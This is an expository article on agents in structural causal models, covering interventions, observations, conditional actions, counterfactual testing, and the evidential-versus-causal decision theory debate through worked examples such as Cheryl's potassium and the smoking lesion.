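# Agents in structural causal models: actions as interventions with partial observation, utility, and the value of information

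## Structural equations, contexts and interventions

A structural causal model describes mathematically how a set of variables determine one another's values. It has one equation for each variable it explains. Each equation represents a mechanism that runs in one direction, so changing a quantity on the right-hand side changes the value on the left, but not the reverse. Economists, epidemiologists, computer scientists and philosophers use these models to work out what would happen if somebody changed one part of a system, which correlations alone cannot show.

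The models themselves contain no agent, so decision theorists have begun to add one who can set some of the variables, sees some of the results, prefers some results to others, and is initially unsure which model is correct. The fullest treatment is *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026), which adds an agent to the standard structural equations, so this section starts with those equations.

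### Variables, equations and contexts

A causal model M divides its variables into exogenous variables, which get their values from factors outside the model, and endogenous variables, which get theirs from the model's structural equations. Each endogenous variable has one equation, a function that takes the values of the other variables and returns the value of that variable. Whether a variable is exogenous or endogenous depends on the problem. In *Subjective Causality*, Halpern and Piermont (2024) give the example of interest rates, which are endogenous when the Federal Reserve is deciding whether to change them and more or less exogenous when a company is deciding whether to borrow at the going rate.

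The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) has an example small enough to compute by hand. A woman named Cheryl is short of potassium on 20% of days, but she cannot feel the shortage itself. It tends to make her eat a banana on her way to work, and it also tends to give her a migraine. Each has probability 0.9 on the days she is deficient and 0.1 on other days.

The encyclopedia states the example in probabilities, but equations can produce the same numbers. Let D, B and H be endogenous variables that equal 1 when Cheryl is deficient, eats a banana and has a migraine (a headache, hence H), and 0 otherwise. Let U_D, U_B and U_H be exogenous variables, also 0 or 1, that stand for everything else that bears on each. The equations are:

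- D = U_D
- B = D if U_B = 0, and B = 1 − D if U_B = 1
- H = D if U_H = 0, and H = 1 − D if U_H = 1

So when U_B = 1, Cheryl does the opposite of what her potassium level would normally lead her to do that morning, and when U_H = 1, the migraine outcome is the opposite of what its causes would normally produce.

A context, written u, is one assignment of values to all the exogenous variables. In the context where U_D = 1, U_B = 0 and U_H = 1, the first equation gives D = 1, the second gives B = 1, and the third gives H = 0, so Cheryl is deficient, eats her banana and avoids the migraine. The model and context together determine a complete assignment, meaning a value for every variable in the model.

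All the chance in the example therefore sits in the context. Each morning brings a new one, drawn from a probability distribution π. Here π makes the three exogenous variables independent, with probability 0.2 that U_D = 1 and 0.1 for each of the other two. Eight contexts are possible:

| U_D, U_B, U_H | Probability | D | B | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.648 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.072 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
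| 0, 1, 0 | 0.072 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.008 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.162 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0.018 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.018 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.002 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Formally, the equation for B takes all five other variables as inputs, but most of them do not affect its output. A variable X depends on Y if, for at least one way of holding all the other variables fixed, changing Y changes X. By this definition, B depends only on D and U_B. A causal graph has an arrow from Y to X whenever X depends on Y. Cheryl's graph has arrows from D to B, from D to H, and from each exogenous variable to its own endogenous variable.

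The graph contains less information than the equations. The arrows would be the same if potassium shortage prevented migraines, with H = 1 − D on ordinary days. Both the graph and the equations also depend on many conditions they do not include. In the encyclopedia's other example, a gas grill's flame depends on the gas level and the igniter. The model does not include oxygen, but its equations hold only while there is enough of it.

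Cheryl's model is acyclic, meaning that following the arrows from a variable never leads back to it. Each context therefore has exactly one outcome, because one can solve for D first and then for B and H, with the inputs known at every step. Cyclic models are not guaranteed to have a unique solution. Halpern, in *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning*, gives the pair X = Y and Y = X, which has two solutions if both variables range over 0 and 1. Replacing the second equation with Y = 1 − X leaves no solution. Acyclicity is sufficient for a unique solution but not necessary, since X = Y and Y = −X, over the values −1, 0 and 1, have only the solution X = Y = 0.

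Wold and Strotz (1960), in *Recursive vs. Nonrecursive Systems*, interpreted cyclic systems as approximations to an underlying causal chain, or as descriptions of the equilibrium in which that chain comes to rest, as with supply and demand. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø nevertheless use only acyclic models, which is convenient for a theory of action because each action then has one definite result in each context. With finitely many variables and values, there are also only finitely many models for the agent to be unsure about, but the number can be very large. In Cheryl's case there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, candidate functions for B alone, before the ban on cycles removes some of them.

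### Setting a variable and seeing it

An intervention on X, written X←x, replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged. Applying X←x to M gives a new causal model with the same variables. One intervention can set several variables at once, as long as they are all endogenous.

Suppose someone hands Cheryl a banana and makes sure that she eats it, whatever her potassium level. This intervention, written B←1, replaces the second equation with B = 1, leaves the other two unchanged, and removes the arrows into B from the graph. Randomised drug trials aim to remove arrows in the same way. A coin flip decides who gets the drug, so education and health insurance, which ordinarily influence who takes it, no longer do.

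We can compare two probabilities of a migraine. The first applies when an onlooker sees Cheryl eating a banana on an ordinary morning. Four rows of the table have B = 1, and their probabilities add up to 0.26. Two of those rows also have H = 1, and their probabilities add up to 0.17. The probability of a migraine given that B is *seen* to be 1 is therefore 0.17 / 0.26, or about 0.65.

In the second case somebody *sets* B to 1. The intervention overwrites the B column with ones but keeps every row, because it does not select among contexts. The H column does not change, since B does not appear in the equation for H. The probabilities of the rows with H = 1 add up to 0.072 + 0.008 + 0.162 + 0.018 = 0.26. (This happens to equal the probability of a banana because the numbers are symmetrical.) The probability of a migraine is 0.65 after observing that the banana was eaten, but 0.26 after setting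 B to 1.

The difference comes from the common cause. Seeing Cheryl eat a banana raises the probability of a shortage (D = 1) from 0.2 to 0.18 / 0.26, about 0.69, and a shortage makes a migraine more likely. Forcing her to eat one leaves the probability of a shortage at 0.2, because her potassium level did not affect whether she ate it. Where there is no common cause, the two probabilities are equal. For example, seeing that D = 1 and setting D to 1 both give a migraine a probability of 0.9. They are also equal for B once the value of D is known, so the effect of an intervention can be computed even if nobody has performed it. The calculation takes the probability of a migraine given a banana at each value of D and weights it by the probability of that value: 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. Whether Cheryl's own decision to eat a banana counts as setting B is a separate and long-running dispute.

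That shortcut works only for someone who already has the right graph. In a rival model, the arrow between B and D runs the other way, so that bananas cause the shortage and the shortage causes migraines. With suitable probabilities, this chain gives every combination of D, B and H the frequency shown in the table, so watching Cheryl could never distinguish the two models. In the rival model, though, B←1 leads to a migraine with probability 0.65. Making Cheryl eat bananas for a few weeks would therefore show which model is right. This is the basic reason an agent who can act may learn things that an observer cannot.

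Intervening and then observing the result differs from observing a result and then asking what an intervention would have done. Suppose that a doctor gives a patient a drug and then sees that she has not recovered. The probability that she recovered, given the treatment and the observation, is trivially zero. Suppose instead that one hears only that a patient did not recover, and asks whether she would have recovered had she taken the drug. One then has to reason back from the bad outcome to its likely causes (perhaps she never had the drug, perhaps her immune system is weak) before changing any equation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Halpern and his co-authors need only the first, simpler kind of case, because their agent intervenes first and then observes, in the same context.

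Much of this depends on the assumption that an intervention "leaves every other equation alone". *Causal Inference* (2025), a review of three frameworks for the subject, describes structural models as emphasising the invariance of mechanisms under intervention. Real policies often seem to violate this assumption. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright objected that a policy may change many things besides its target, some of them unforeseen, and the economist Robert Lucas blamed the failed forecasts of the 1960s and 1970s on equations that changed when the policy regime did. The computer scientist Judea Pearl answers both in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus* (2014). He argues that if a policy meant to change X also disturbs other variables, then "set X to x" was the wrong description of it, and one should compute the effect of everything the policy does.

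This seems logically right, but it shifts the difficulty to whoever intervenes, who must now know everything that the act sets. An agent can be wrong about that as easily as she can be wrong about an equation.

### Where the framework came from

Halpern traces structural equations to the biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s. According to Pearl, their use for predicting the effects of policy began with the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943. Haavelmo considered a pair of equations, y = ax + ε₁ and x = by + ε₂, where the ε terms stand for omitted factors, and showed that ax is not the average value of y among cases where x is observed. He interpreted a as the amount by which y would change if a government that controlled x changed it by one unit. To predict the effect of holding national income at a fixed level, he added a term to the income equation for government spending that adjusts to keep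 income constant, and left the equations for consumption and investment unchanged. In 1953 Herbert Simon published the work that the economist LeRoy singles out among that generation's attempts to define causation formally. In 1960 Wold and Strotz deleted the equation for the controlled variable instead of modifying it. In the 1990s Pearl and others represented this deletion as the removal of arrows from a graph, and Pearl worked out rules for calculating with it. Many economists remained unenthusiastic about the graphs. LeRoy guesses that they are uneasy about where the arrows come from, since they expect to derive a model from people's preferences, their endowments and the structure of the market, and such a derivation produces no arrows.

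In 2000, Halpern gave a set of axioms from which one can prove every statement about interventions that holds in all acyclic models. Some are close to truisms, such as the axiom that X has the value x after X←x. Composition is a more interesting axiom. If an intervention already gives W the value w, then also setting W to w changes nothing. For example, in the context where Cheryl is deficient and nothing odd happens, D←0 leads her to skip the banana, so D←0 together with B←0 must leave her head in the same state as D←0 alone. Another axiom rules out cycles of influence. Halpern and Piermont later adapted axioms of this kind into conditions on what a person prefers to do.

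### What the equations leave out

This formalism does not represent an agent who intervenes. Halpern attributes the change in an equation to an "external action" whose cause the model omits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains that an intervention in Pearl's framework has "no essential connection with human action"; a lightning strike, for example, could be one.

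The equations also don't distinguish interventions that a person could carry out from those that nobody could. Cheryl can decide whether to eat the banana, but she can't directly set her migraine to 0, even though H←0 is as well defined as B←0. Halpern's framework of 2000 implicitly allowed every intervention. *Reasoning About Causal Models With Infinitely Many Variables* (2021) adds a list of allowed interventions to the specification of the model, but doesn't tie the list to a particular agent. The equations determine both Cheryl's potassium level and her headache, but they don't specify that she notices only the headache. They also don't represent her preferences, such as whether she would give up the pleasure of a banana to avoid a migraine.

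Halpern and colleagues give the agent a set of available actions, each of which pairs an intervention with the variables whose resulting values she will see. They add an endogenous variable, UTIL, whose value is her utility in the period. Because she does not know which causal model is true, they also give her probabilities over the possible models, which she revises after she acts and sees the resulting values.

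## An action as an intervention plus a set of observed variables

Halpern and colleagues define an action as a pair a = (X←x, Y), where X←x is an intervention on zero or more endogenous variables and Y is the set of variables whose resulting values the agent will see. If Cheryl makes herself eat a banana and then notices whether she gets a migraine, her action is (B←1, {H}), assuming her own decision counts as setting B.

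In a given model and context, an action has exactly one result. We find it by carrying out the intervention, solving the equations, and reading off the values of the variables in Y. An observation, written ⟨X←x, Y = y⟩, records what the agent set and what she then saw. If Cheryl takes the action (B←1, {H}) in the context where U_D = 1, U_B = 0 and U_H = 1, then D = 1, B = 1 and H = 0, and her observation is ⟨B←1, H = 0⟩.

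She sees neither her potassium level nor the context. Four of the eight contexts would have given her the same observation, with a total probability of 0.74. In the rival model, where bananas cause the shortage, that observation has probability 0.35, so a morning without a migraine is some evidence for the original model.

### What the definition allows

The agent can set only endogenous variables, because an exogenous variable has no equation to replace, but she may observe both kinds. Some exogenous variables, such as the weather or interest rates, are easy to observe, but U_H is not, because it stands for everything else that affects a migraine. If Cheryl could observe U_H, she could work out her potassium level from whether she has a headache. For example, when U_H = 1 and H = 0, only D = 1 satisfies the equation.

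If a variable is in both X and Y, its observed value must equal the value the agent set. So ⟨B←1, B = 0⟩ is not a possible observation, and Cheryl learns nothing from watching B after she has set it. Interventions therefore always succeed. Observations are also always accurate, because the agent sees the true value of every variable in Y. To represent a clumsy agent or a faulty instrument, the modeller has to add variables. For example, Cheryl could set whether she tries to eat the banana, with B depending on both that attempt and an exogenous variable for accidents. She could also observe the reading on a potassium test, which sometimes differs from D, instead of D itself.

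The agent chooses from a set A of available actions. An intervention can leave each of Cheryl's three endogenous variables alone, set it to 0, or set it to 1, which makes 27 interventions. Her six variables have 64 subsets that could be observed, so there are 1,728 pairs of an intervention and an observed set. A realistic A might contain three of these pairs: eat a banana, refuse one, or follow habit, observing B and H afterwards in each case.

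In *A Resource-Aware Structural Causal Semantics for Feasibility Analysis of Counterfactuals*, Chakraborty, Pym and Caulfield point out that procedures, authority, permissions and the need to coordinate limit what real agents can do. The set A can represent such limits by omitting actions. Because each action in A pairs an intervention with a set of observed variables, A can also allow an observation only with a particular intervention, as when a surgeon can inspect an organ only by operating. However, A is the same in every period, so it cannot directly represent a morning when Cheryl has run out of bananas.

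### Watching, acting blind and paying to look

An agent who sets nothing and observes {D, B, H} can never tell the original model from the rival one.

At the other extreme, (B←1, ∅) sets B to 1 and reveals nothing. Every model gives the empty observation probability 1, so the agent's beliefs don't change. Halpern and colleagues think it reasonable, though not necessary, to assume that the agent always sees UTIL. Every action then reveals at least her utility, which may tell her something about the other variables.

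Two actions can also share an intervention and differ only in which variables the agent observes. In one of Halpern and colleagues' examples, the exogenous variable is a number from 0 to 99, and the agent sets a variable to r or l and sees only whether her utility is 1 or 0. Setting it to r gives a utility of 1 when the number is at least 25 in one model and at least 50 in another, so a utility of 0 after r is possible in both. If the agent also saw that the number was 30, a utility of 0 after r would rule out the first model.

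The observed set Y does not appear in any equation, so (B←1, {H}) and (B←1, {D, H}) give Cheryl the same utility in every context, even though the second gives her more information. Real observation often takes money or time, or causes discomfort, and Halpern and colleagues' definition has no separate term for these drawbacks.

We can still represent it with the existing parts by adding an endogenous variable T for taking a blood test, with the equation T = 0, so that no test happens unless Cheryl intervenes. Let UTIL = −10H − T, which makes a migraine ten times as bad as a test. Let A include (B←1, {H}) and the action that sets B and T to 1 and reveals {D, H}, but not (B←1, {D, H}). Cheryl can now see her potassium level only by taking the test. Her expected utility for the day is −2.6 without the test and −3.6 with it, so the test is worth taking only if the result raises her expected utility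 from later choices by more than 1.

*Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) instead assigns each candidate experiment a cost outside the causal model. An experiment that nobody can conduct may have infinite cost, which has the same effect as leaving an action out of A. This approach is simpler, but a variable such as T can also represent side effects. If drawing blood lowered Cheryl's potassium, for instance, T would appear in the equation for D as well.

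### Seeing before acting

The agent observes the values of Y only after intervening, so they cannot guide that intervention. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that Cheryl can take a fictional tablet, K, which she normally does not take. It prevents a migraine whenever she would have had one and causes a migraine whenever she would not. By performing the action (K←1, {D, H}), she learns whether she was deficient, but only after she has swallowed the tablet, and she would like to know D before taking it.

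Halpern and Piermont allow for this with conditional actions. To carry out "if φ then A else B", the agent performs action A when φ, a statement about the values of variables, is true, and action B when it is false. φ can concern exogenous variables, as in "if the interest rate is 5% then borrow $1,000,000". One finds the result by first solving the equations with no intervention to check whether φ is true, then performing the selected action and solving again in the same context.

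Conditional actions make a large difference to Cheryl:

| When Cheryl takes the tablet | Probability of a migraine |
|---|---|
| Always | 0.74 |
| Never | 0.26 |
| If she has eaten a banana (B = 1) | 0.18 |
| If she is deficient (D = 1) | 0.10 |
| If she would otherwise get a migraine (H = 1) | 0 |

Following the rule in the last row requires foresight, because Cheryl would have to know about the migraine before deciding whether to prevent it. Halpern and Piermont's definition still permits the rule, because φ can concern any variable, including the effects of the variable she is about to set. It also permits "if B = 1 then B←0", which describes someone who puts the banana down whenever she would otherwise have eaten it. This is not a problem for their theory, which uses preferences between hypothetical actions to infer what a person believes. But a theory of what an agent actually does needs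 to restrict φ.

Influence diagrams, a notation from decision analysis, include such a restriction. They are graphs with separate kinds of node for chance variables, decisions and utility. An arrow from a variable into a decision node is an information link, which means the decision-maker will know the variable's value when she chooses. She picks a rule that assigns a choice to each value she might see. With a link from D to K, Cheryl has four possible rules: take the tablet always, never, only when deficient, or only when not deficient. A link from H to K is impossible because K already affects H and the diagram must not contain a cycle.

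Halpern and colleagues' actions contain no condition φ, but a modeller can build one into the equations. Let G be an endogenous variable that represents whether Cheryl follows a rule, and let K = 0 if G = 0 and K = D if G = 1. The ordinary intervention G←1 then makes Cheryl take the tablet exactly when she is deficient, which lowers her probability of a migraine to 0.10.

### Logics of knowing, observing and intervening

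Logicians have also modeled acting and observing together, but without probabilities. *Thinking About Causation* (Barbero, Schulz and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent by one set of structural equations and all the complete assignments of values to variables she considers possible. Its formal language has operators for what she knows, for observing that something is true, and for intervening.

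In their example, Billie faces a button connected to a sprinkler through a circuit breaker. She knows the sprinkler runs only if the button is down and the circuit is closed. She can see that the button is up and the sprinkler is off, but she can't see the circuit. The language can express that Billie does not know whether pushing the button would start the sprinkler, and that if she pushed it and saw the sprinkler running, she would know the circuit was closed.

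This logic treats intervention and observation as separate steps. An intervention changes every assignment that Billie considers possible but eliminates none, so by one axiom she knows something after an intervention if and only if she already knew that it would be true after that intervention. Billie learns nothing from pushing the button until she also observes the sprinkler.

A sequel, *Observing interventions* (2023), combines intervention with observation as a first step towards a logic of learning from experiments. It marks certain variables as observable, and after an intervention the agent discards every assignment that disagrees with their actual values. For example, Sarah has a flashlight that needs charged batteries. When she presses the button and sees no light, she learns that the batteries are empty, which she could not have discovered by imagining the experiment. This is close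 to Halpern and colleagues' definition of an action, except that the observable variables are fixed in advance, so Sarah cannot choose whether to look when she presses the button.

Both logics assume that the agent knows the structural equations, so she can learn the values of variables but not the causal laws. Billie can find out that the circuit is open, but she cannot wonder whether anyone ever wired the button to the sprinkler. In a particular case, a modeller can add an exogenous variable for the wiring, which turns ignorance of a law into ignorance of a value. More generally, the equations can differ between the possibilities the agent considers, and Halpern and colleagues do this by giving her probabilities over causal models. *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) notes that the work on knowledge and causality also does not cover interventions on beliefs, such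 as making Alice believe that a vaccine is effective.

### What the same context would have produced

Sarah sees her flashlight with the button up and then with it down, and the comparison is informative because the batteries have not changed in between. Halpern and colleagues' agent cannot make such a comparison, because she takes one action per period and the next period brings a new context. Once Cheryl has taken a tablet on Monday, she can never see how Monday would have gone without it. She can skip the tablet on Tuesday, but Tuesday's context may be different.

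This can leave an agent permanently unable to distinguish two causal models. Suppose that U_H is now a fair coin. In one model, H = U_H and the tablet does nothing. In the other, H = U_H without the tablet and H = 1 − U_H with it, so the tablet reverses the outcome every day. Both models give Cheryl a migraine on half of all days, whether or not she takes the tablet. If she sees only K and H, she can't tell the models apart, however she sets K. If she could also see U_H, she could tell them apart on a single day by taking the tablet, since she could calculate what would have happened without it.

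Ilya Shpitser and Pearl, in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012), describe the obstacle in terms of medical trials, where no experiment can both give a person a treatment and withhold it from the same person. Raghavan and Bareinboim, in *Counterfactual Realizability* (2025), show that experiments can still directly sample some combinations of outcomes that belong to conflicting settings, although many researchers had concluded that this was impossible.

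A weaker assumption is that a unit (a patient or one round of a game, for example) can pass through each causal mechanism at most once. Nobody can then sample the same patient's outcome both with and without a drug. But two different mechanisms can receive different values of the same variable. Suppose a college uses one model to screen applicants for admission and another for scholarships, and only the name on a standardised CV reveals an applicant's race. The college can give the two models the same CV under different names. It then sees the same applicant's admission decision under one perceived race and scholarship decision under another.

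Raghavan and Bareinboim simulated training 1,000 pairs of such models. When training penalised unfairness measured by ordinary interventions, nearly half the runs still showed discrimination above 5% on the measure the college cared about. When training used that measure directly, which requires the two-name procedure, nearly all runs met the requirement.

In another of their examples, auditors suspect that an automated system issues speeding tickets based partly on a car's colour. They edit the video so that a blue car looks red, but leave its speed as it was when other drivers were reacting to a blue car. In Halpern and colleagues' notation, this is an ordinary action if the model has separate variables for the car's real colour and its colour in the video. The auditors set the colour in the video and observe the real colour, the speed and the ticket.

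We can do the same for Cheryl by separating her inclination to eat a banana, I, from the eating itself, B, with B = I unless someone intervenes. The action (B←1, {I, H}) then reveals both what she would have done and what happened when she was made to eat. She gets a migraine on 65% of the days when she would have eaten a banana anyway, and on 12% of the others. An experimenter who records only B and H would see the average, 26%.

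Observing one's inclination before acting can also help. Raghavan and Bareinboim describe a social media user who wants to stay within a daily time limit while the platform exploits her habits. She succeeds on 65% of days if she uses whichever device she feels like using, and on 70% if she chooses at random. She succeeds on 75% if she notes her inclination and then chooses the device that works best given that inclination. This rises to 80% if she also logs in on a randomly chosen device to see which advertisement she gets before making the final choice.

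Raghavan and Bareinboim also give an algorithm that determines whether a given set of experimental abilities is enough to sample a given combination of outcomes. If the experimenter can control separately what each mechanism receives, the test is to trace each outcome back through its causes. Sampling is possible unless some variable appears under two different settings. An experimenter can therefore sample a patient's natural choice of treatment together with the outcome under an assigned treatment, but cannot also include the outcome that the natural choice would have led to. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) also uses this result and specifies which physical operations are available, much as Halpern and colleagues do with A. In *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data*, Raghavan and Bareinboim (2026) study what else one can infer from such samples.

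The algorithm requires a causal graph as input, but Halpern and colleagues' agent may be unsure which graph is right. In the college example, if an applicant's address also reveals race, changing the name no longer controls the race each model infers, so the college's samples don't measure what it thinks they do.

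## Whether an agent's choice is an intervention

Cheryl's causal model gives two answers to the question of how likely a migraine is if she decides to eat a banana. The probability is 0.65 if her decision is just one more observation of B = 1, and 0.26 if her decision sets B to 1. Halpern and colleagues use 0.26, because an action in their theory always replaces an equation. The argument for doing so has three premises:

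1. An intervention cuts a variable off from its usual causes, so the variable's new value carries no information about them.
2. An agent's choice fixes the value of the variable that represents her act, so the choice is an intervention on that variable.
3. An agent should evaluate each act using the probabilities that would hold if she chose it.

If these are all true, the agent should calculate an act's expected utility by intervening on the act variable instead of conditioning on it. Most of the dispute concerns the claim that a choice is an intervention, because choices have causes. Suppose a shortage of potassium makes Cheryl want bananas, so she eats them. Her choice is then one step in the mechanism that the equation for B describes, so it seems odd to say that the choice replaces that equation.

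### The smoking lesion and Newcomb's problem

The usual test case is the smoking lesion problem, which has the same graph as Cheryl's model. A genetic lesion makes people more likely to smoke and to get cancer. People enjoy smoking, and in most versions it does not cause cancer. The question is whether someone who doesn't know if she has the lesion should smoke.

Let L = 1 if a person has the lesion, S = 1 if they smoke, and C = 1 if they get cancer. Suppose 20% of people have the lesion. Of those with the lesion, 80% smoke and 50% get cancer. Of everyone else, 20% smoke and 5% get cancer. Within each group, smokers and non-smokers are equally likely to get cancer. Let UTIL = 10S − 100C.

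| Calculation | Probability of the lesion | Probability of cancer | Expected UTIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on S = 1 | 0.50 | 0.275 | −17.5 |
| Conditioning on S = 0 | 0.06 | 0.076 | −7.6 |
| Setting S to 1 | 0.20 | 0.14 | −4 |
| Setting S to 0 | 0.20 | 0.14 | −14 |

An agent who conditions on smoking or abstaining will abstain, because half of smokers have the lesion and few non-smokers do. An agent who treats the choice as an intervention will smoke, because the probability of the lesion is the same either way and smoking adds pleasure. Under evidential decision theory, agents should rank acts by conditioning on them, and under causal decision theory, they should rank acts by their effects. Most philosophers think the agent should smoke, since abstaining doesn't remove a lesion.

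Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, is much more controversial. The agent receives a box that contains either $1,000,000 or nothing, and she may also take a second box that contains $1,000. A very accurate predictor has already put the million in the first box if and only if it predicted that she would leave the second box. Taking only the first box is called one-boxing, and taking both is called two-boxing.

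Suppose the prediction is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. Conditioning on the choice gives an expected payoff of $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. With these prizes, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Intervening on the choice, however, has no effect on an earlier prediction. If the million is there with probability p, the expected payoff is p × $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 more for two-boxing. Halpern and colleagues' agent would therefore take both boxes if she believed her choice did not influence the prediction.

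### Choices that have causes

Glymour and Meek (1994), in *Conditioning and Intervening*, argued that much of this debate was misplaced and that the disputes depend on whether the agent conditions on an event or on an action to bring that event about. We can show the difference by adding to the smoking example a variable I with the values "smoke", "abstain" and "idle". When I is "idle", S follows its usual equation, and otherwise I determines S. If I is independent of the lesion, conditioning on I = "smoke" leaves the probability of the lesion at 0.2 and gives an expected utility of −4. Even an evidential decision theorist who is sure that she is acting through I will then smoke.

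But I may not be independent of the lesion. In the blog post *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that this approach requires a kind of free will that agents may not have. Almost nobody believes that robots have it, yet robots still face decisions. Schwarz also imagines a version of Newcomb's problem in which random electromagnetic fluctuations in the agent's muscles sometimes cause her to take one box. These fluctuations make her act less dependent on the disposition that the predictor has detected, which is what an intervention is supposed to do. Schwarz nevertheless thinks it would be wrong to evaluate her options by considering such interventions, which seems right because a muscle twitch is not a choice.

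Causal decision theorists can avoid the problem by dropping the claim that choices are uncaused. The philosophers David Lewis and Brian Skyrms formulated the theory in terms of hypotheses about what the agent cannot influence. The agent calculates the expected utility of an act under each hypothesis and weights the results by her current probabilities for the hypotheses. In the smoking example, she gives the lesion a probability of 0.2, so smoking is worth 0.2 × (−40) + 0.8 × 5 = −4, and abstaining is worth 0.2 × (−50) + 0.8 × (−5) = −14. Intervening gave the same values, but this calculation does not require her choice to be independent of the lesion.

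The disagreement is then about whether an agent should treat her own act as evidence about things it cannot affect. Someone who thinks she should can still defend smoking in many cases. Suppose the lesion makes people smoke only by giving them a craving, and the agent can tell whether she has the craving. Once she takes it into account, her choice gives her no further information about the lesion, and smoking is better by 10 even if she conditions on her choice. Philosophers call this the tickle defence. It requires the agent to know enough about her own motives, and people often don't.

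An agent may also be unsure whether she is intervening. Suppose she thinks her choice is independent of the lesion with probability q, and that otherwise the lesion influences her as it does everyone else. For simplicity, suppose also that she is equally likely to smoke in either case. Her probability of cancer is then 0.14q + 0.275(1 − q) conditional on smoking and 0.14q + 0.076(1 − q) conditional on abstaining. She will abstain if q is below about 0.5. A causal decision theorist has to reject this result, since smoking is harmless whatever the value of q. Lewis and Skyrms's method favours smoking by 10 units of utility at every value of q.

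*Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (Hitchcock, 2016) takes up Glymour and Meek's idea that causal decision theory is best understood in terms of interventions, and extends it to exotic cases such as crystal balls and time travellers. Causal graphs are useful for these cases because their arrows can run from later events to earlier ones. If a crystal ball shows an act because the agent will perform it, an arrow runs from the act to the earlier image, and intervening on the act changes the image. The standard version of Newcomb's problem has no arrow from the choice to the prediction.

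Reuben Stern argues that exotic cases require a new way of updating on evidence, and that interventionists can justify it only if they replace their usual conception of choice with one derived from Frank Ramsey. Ramsey held that a deliberating agent treats her present act as open, whatever its causes may look like to someone else. On this conception, premise 2 describes the decision-maker's standpoint, not how her brain works.

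*Decision making, symmetry and structure* (Johnston, Ong and Williamson, 2025) shows that three conditions together can be enough for data to justify treating an action as an intervention. The first is precedent, which means roughly that people have done the same thing before and somebody has recorded the results. The second is that the mechanisms in the causal model are independent of one another, and the third is that the data show a suitable conditional independence. Premise 2 is therefore an assumption that may be reasonable for some decisions and not for others.

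### Intervening as a kind of conditioning

Huber, in *Intervening is Conditioning*, argues that the probabilities after an intervention are themselves conditional probabilities. In an acyclic causal model, the context and the values that someone has set determine everything else. A person who learns only that B = 1 should condition on B = 1. A person who learns that somebody has *made* B equal 1 also knows that the context is still whatever it was before. She should therefore condition on B = 1 within each context, and then average the results using the contexts' original probabilities:

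Pr_x(·) = Σ_u Pr(· | X = x, u) Pr(u)

The formula gives a migraine probability of 0.26 when applied to Cheryl's eight contexts. Huber concludes that at least one version of causal decision theory is a form of evidential decision theory in which the agent conditions on all her evidence. This evidence often includes the fact that she brings about the act entirely by herself.

However, in four of Cheryl's contexts, with a total probability of 0.74, she does not eat a banana. The combination of B = 1 with any of these contexts has probability zero, so the usual definition of conditional probability, which divides by that number, gives no answer. Huber acknowledges the difficulty and notes that one can always consult the causal model. But then the equations supply most of the numbers in the sum. Huber's formula shows that interventional probabilities can have the form of conditional probabilities,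 but calculating them still requires causal knowledge.

The formula is also useful when the agent is unsure which causal model is true. In Stern's interventionist decision theory, as Huber describes it, the agent assigns degrees of certainty to pairs of a causal graph and a probability distribution. The best act can then depend on how she divides up the possible states of the world. Huber argues that calculating expected utilities from the formula avoids this dependence.

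### How people treat their own choices

In psychology, *The causal psycho-logic of choice* (Sloman and Hagmayer, 2006) suggested that when people deliberate, they imagine intervening in a simplified causal model. If so, they should not treat the act they choose as evidence of its usual causes.

Hagmayer and Sloman (2009), in *Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions*, reported four experiments. In the first two, participants based their choices on the causal structure of a scenario rather than the statistical relation between actions and outcomes. Cheryl's two rival models produce the same frequencies, so a person who relied on the statistics would avoid bananas in either case, while a person who relied on the causal structure would avoid them only if bananas caused the shortage. In the other two, participants treated choices and interventions similarly.

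Hagmayer and Sloman also discuss faulty inferences, including self-deception. Cheryl, for example, would deceive herself if she skipped a banana she wanted in order to feel sure her potassium level was normal. The experiments support using interventions in a theory that infers people's beliefs from their preferences, as Halpern and Piermont's does. They cannot show how people *ought* to reason, and an evidential decision theorist could regard the participants as mistaken.

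### Scoring decision theories on a population

Philosophers often claim that one decision theory performs better than another without defining good performance. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) proposes a definition by adding two variables to the structural equations, one for the decision theory an agent follows and one for her subjective model m of the world. Sjölander identifies an agent with a context u, so the distribution π describes a population of agents. In Halpern and colleagues' theory, by contrast, a single agent faces a new context in each period.

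Let A be the act and UTIL(a) the utility that would result from setting A to a. Agents who follow the three theories that Sjölander compares choose the act a that maximises the following quantities:

- **Evidential decision theory:** E(UTIL | A = a; m), the average utility that the agent expects among people who do a.
- **Causal decision theory:** E(UTIL(a); m), the average utility that she expects if everyone were made to do a.
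- **Personal decision theory:** E(UTIL(a, u) | u; m), the utility that she expects for herself if she were made to do a.

When someone follows evidential or causal decision theory, her theory and her subjective model determine her act, so the lesion can affect whether she smokes only through her theory or her model. Sjölander points out that for the lesion to affect smoking in any other way, the population must include people who follow neither theory. So if an agent knows that she follows one of the theories, and that the lesion affects neither her theory nor her beliefs, she can't learn anything about her own genes from other people's smoking habits.

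Sjölander also notes that conditioning and intervening do not differ for an individual agent. If her context u would lead her to choose a, setting A to a changes nothing. The two calculations differ only when they average over agents with different contexts.

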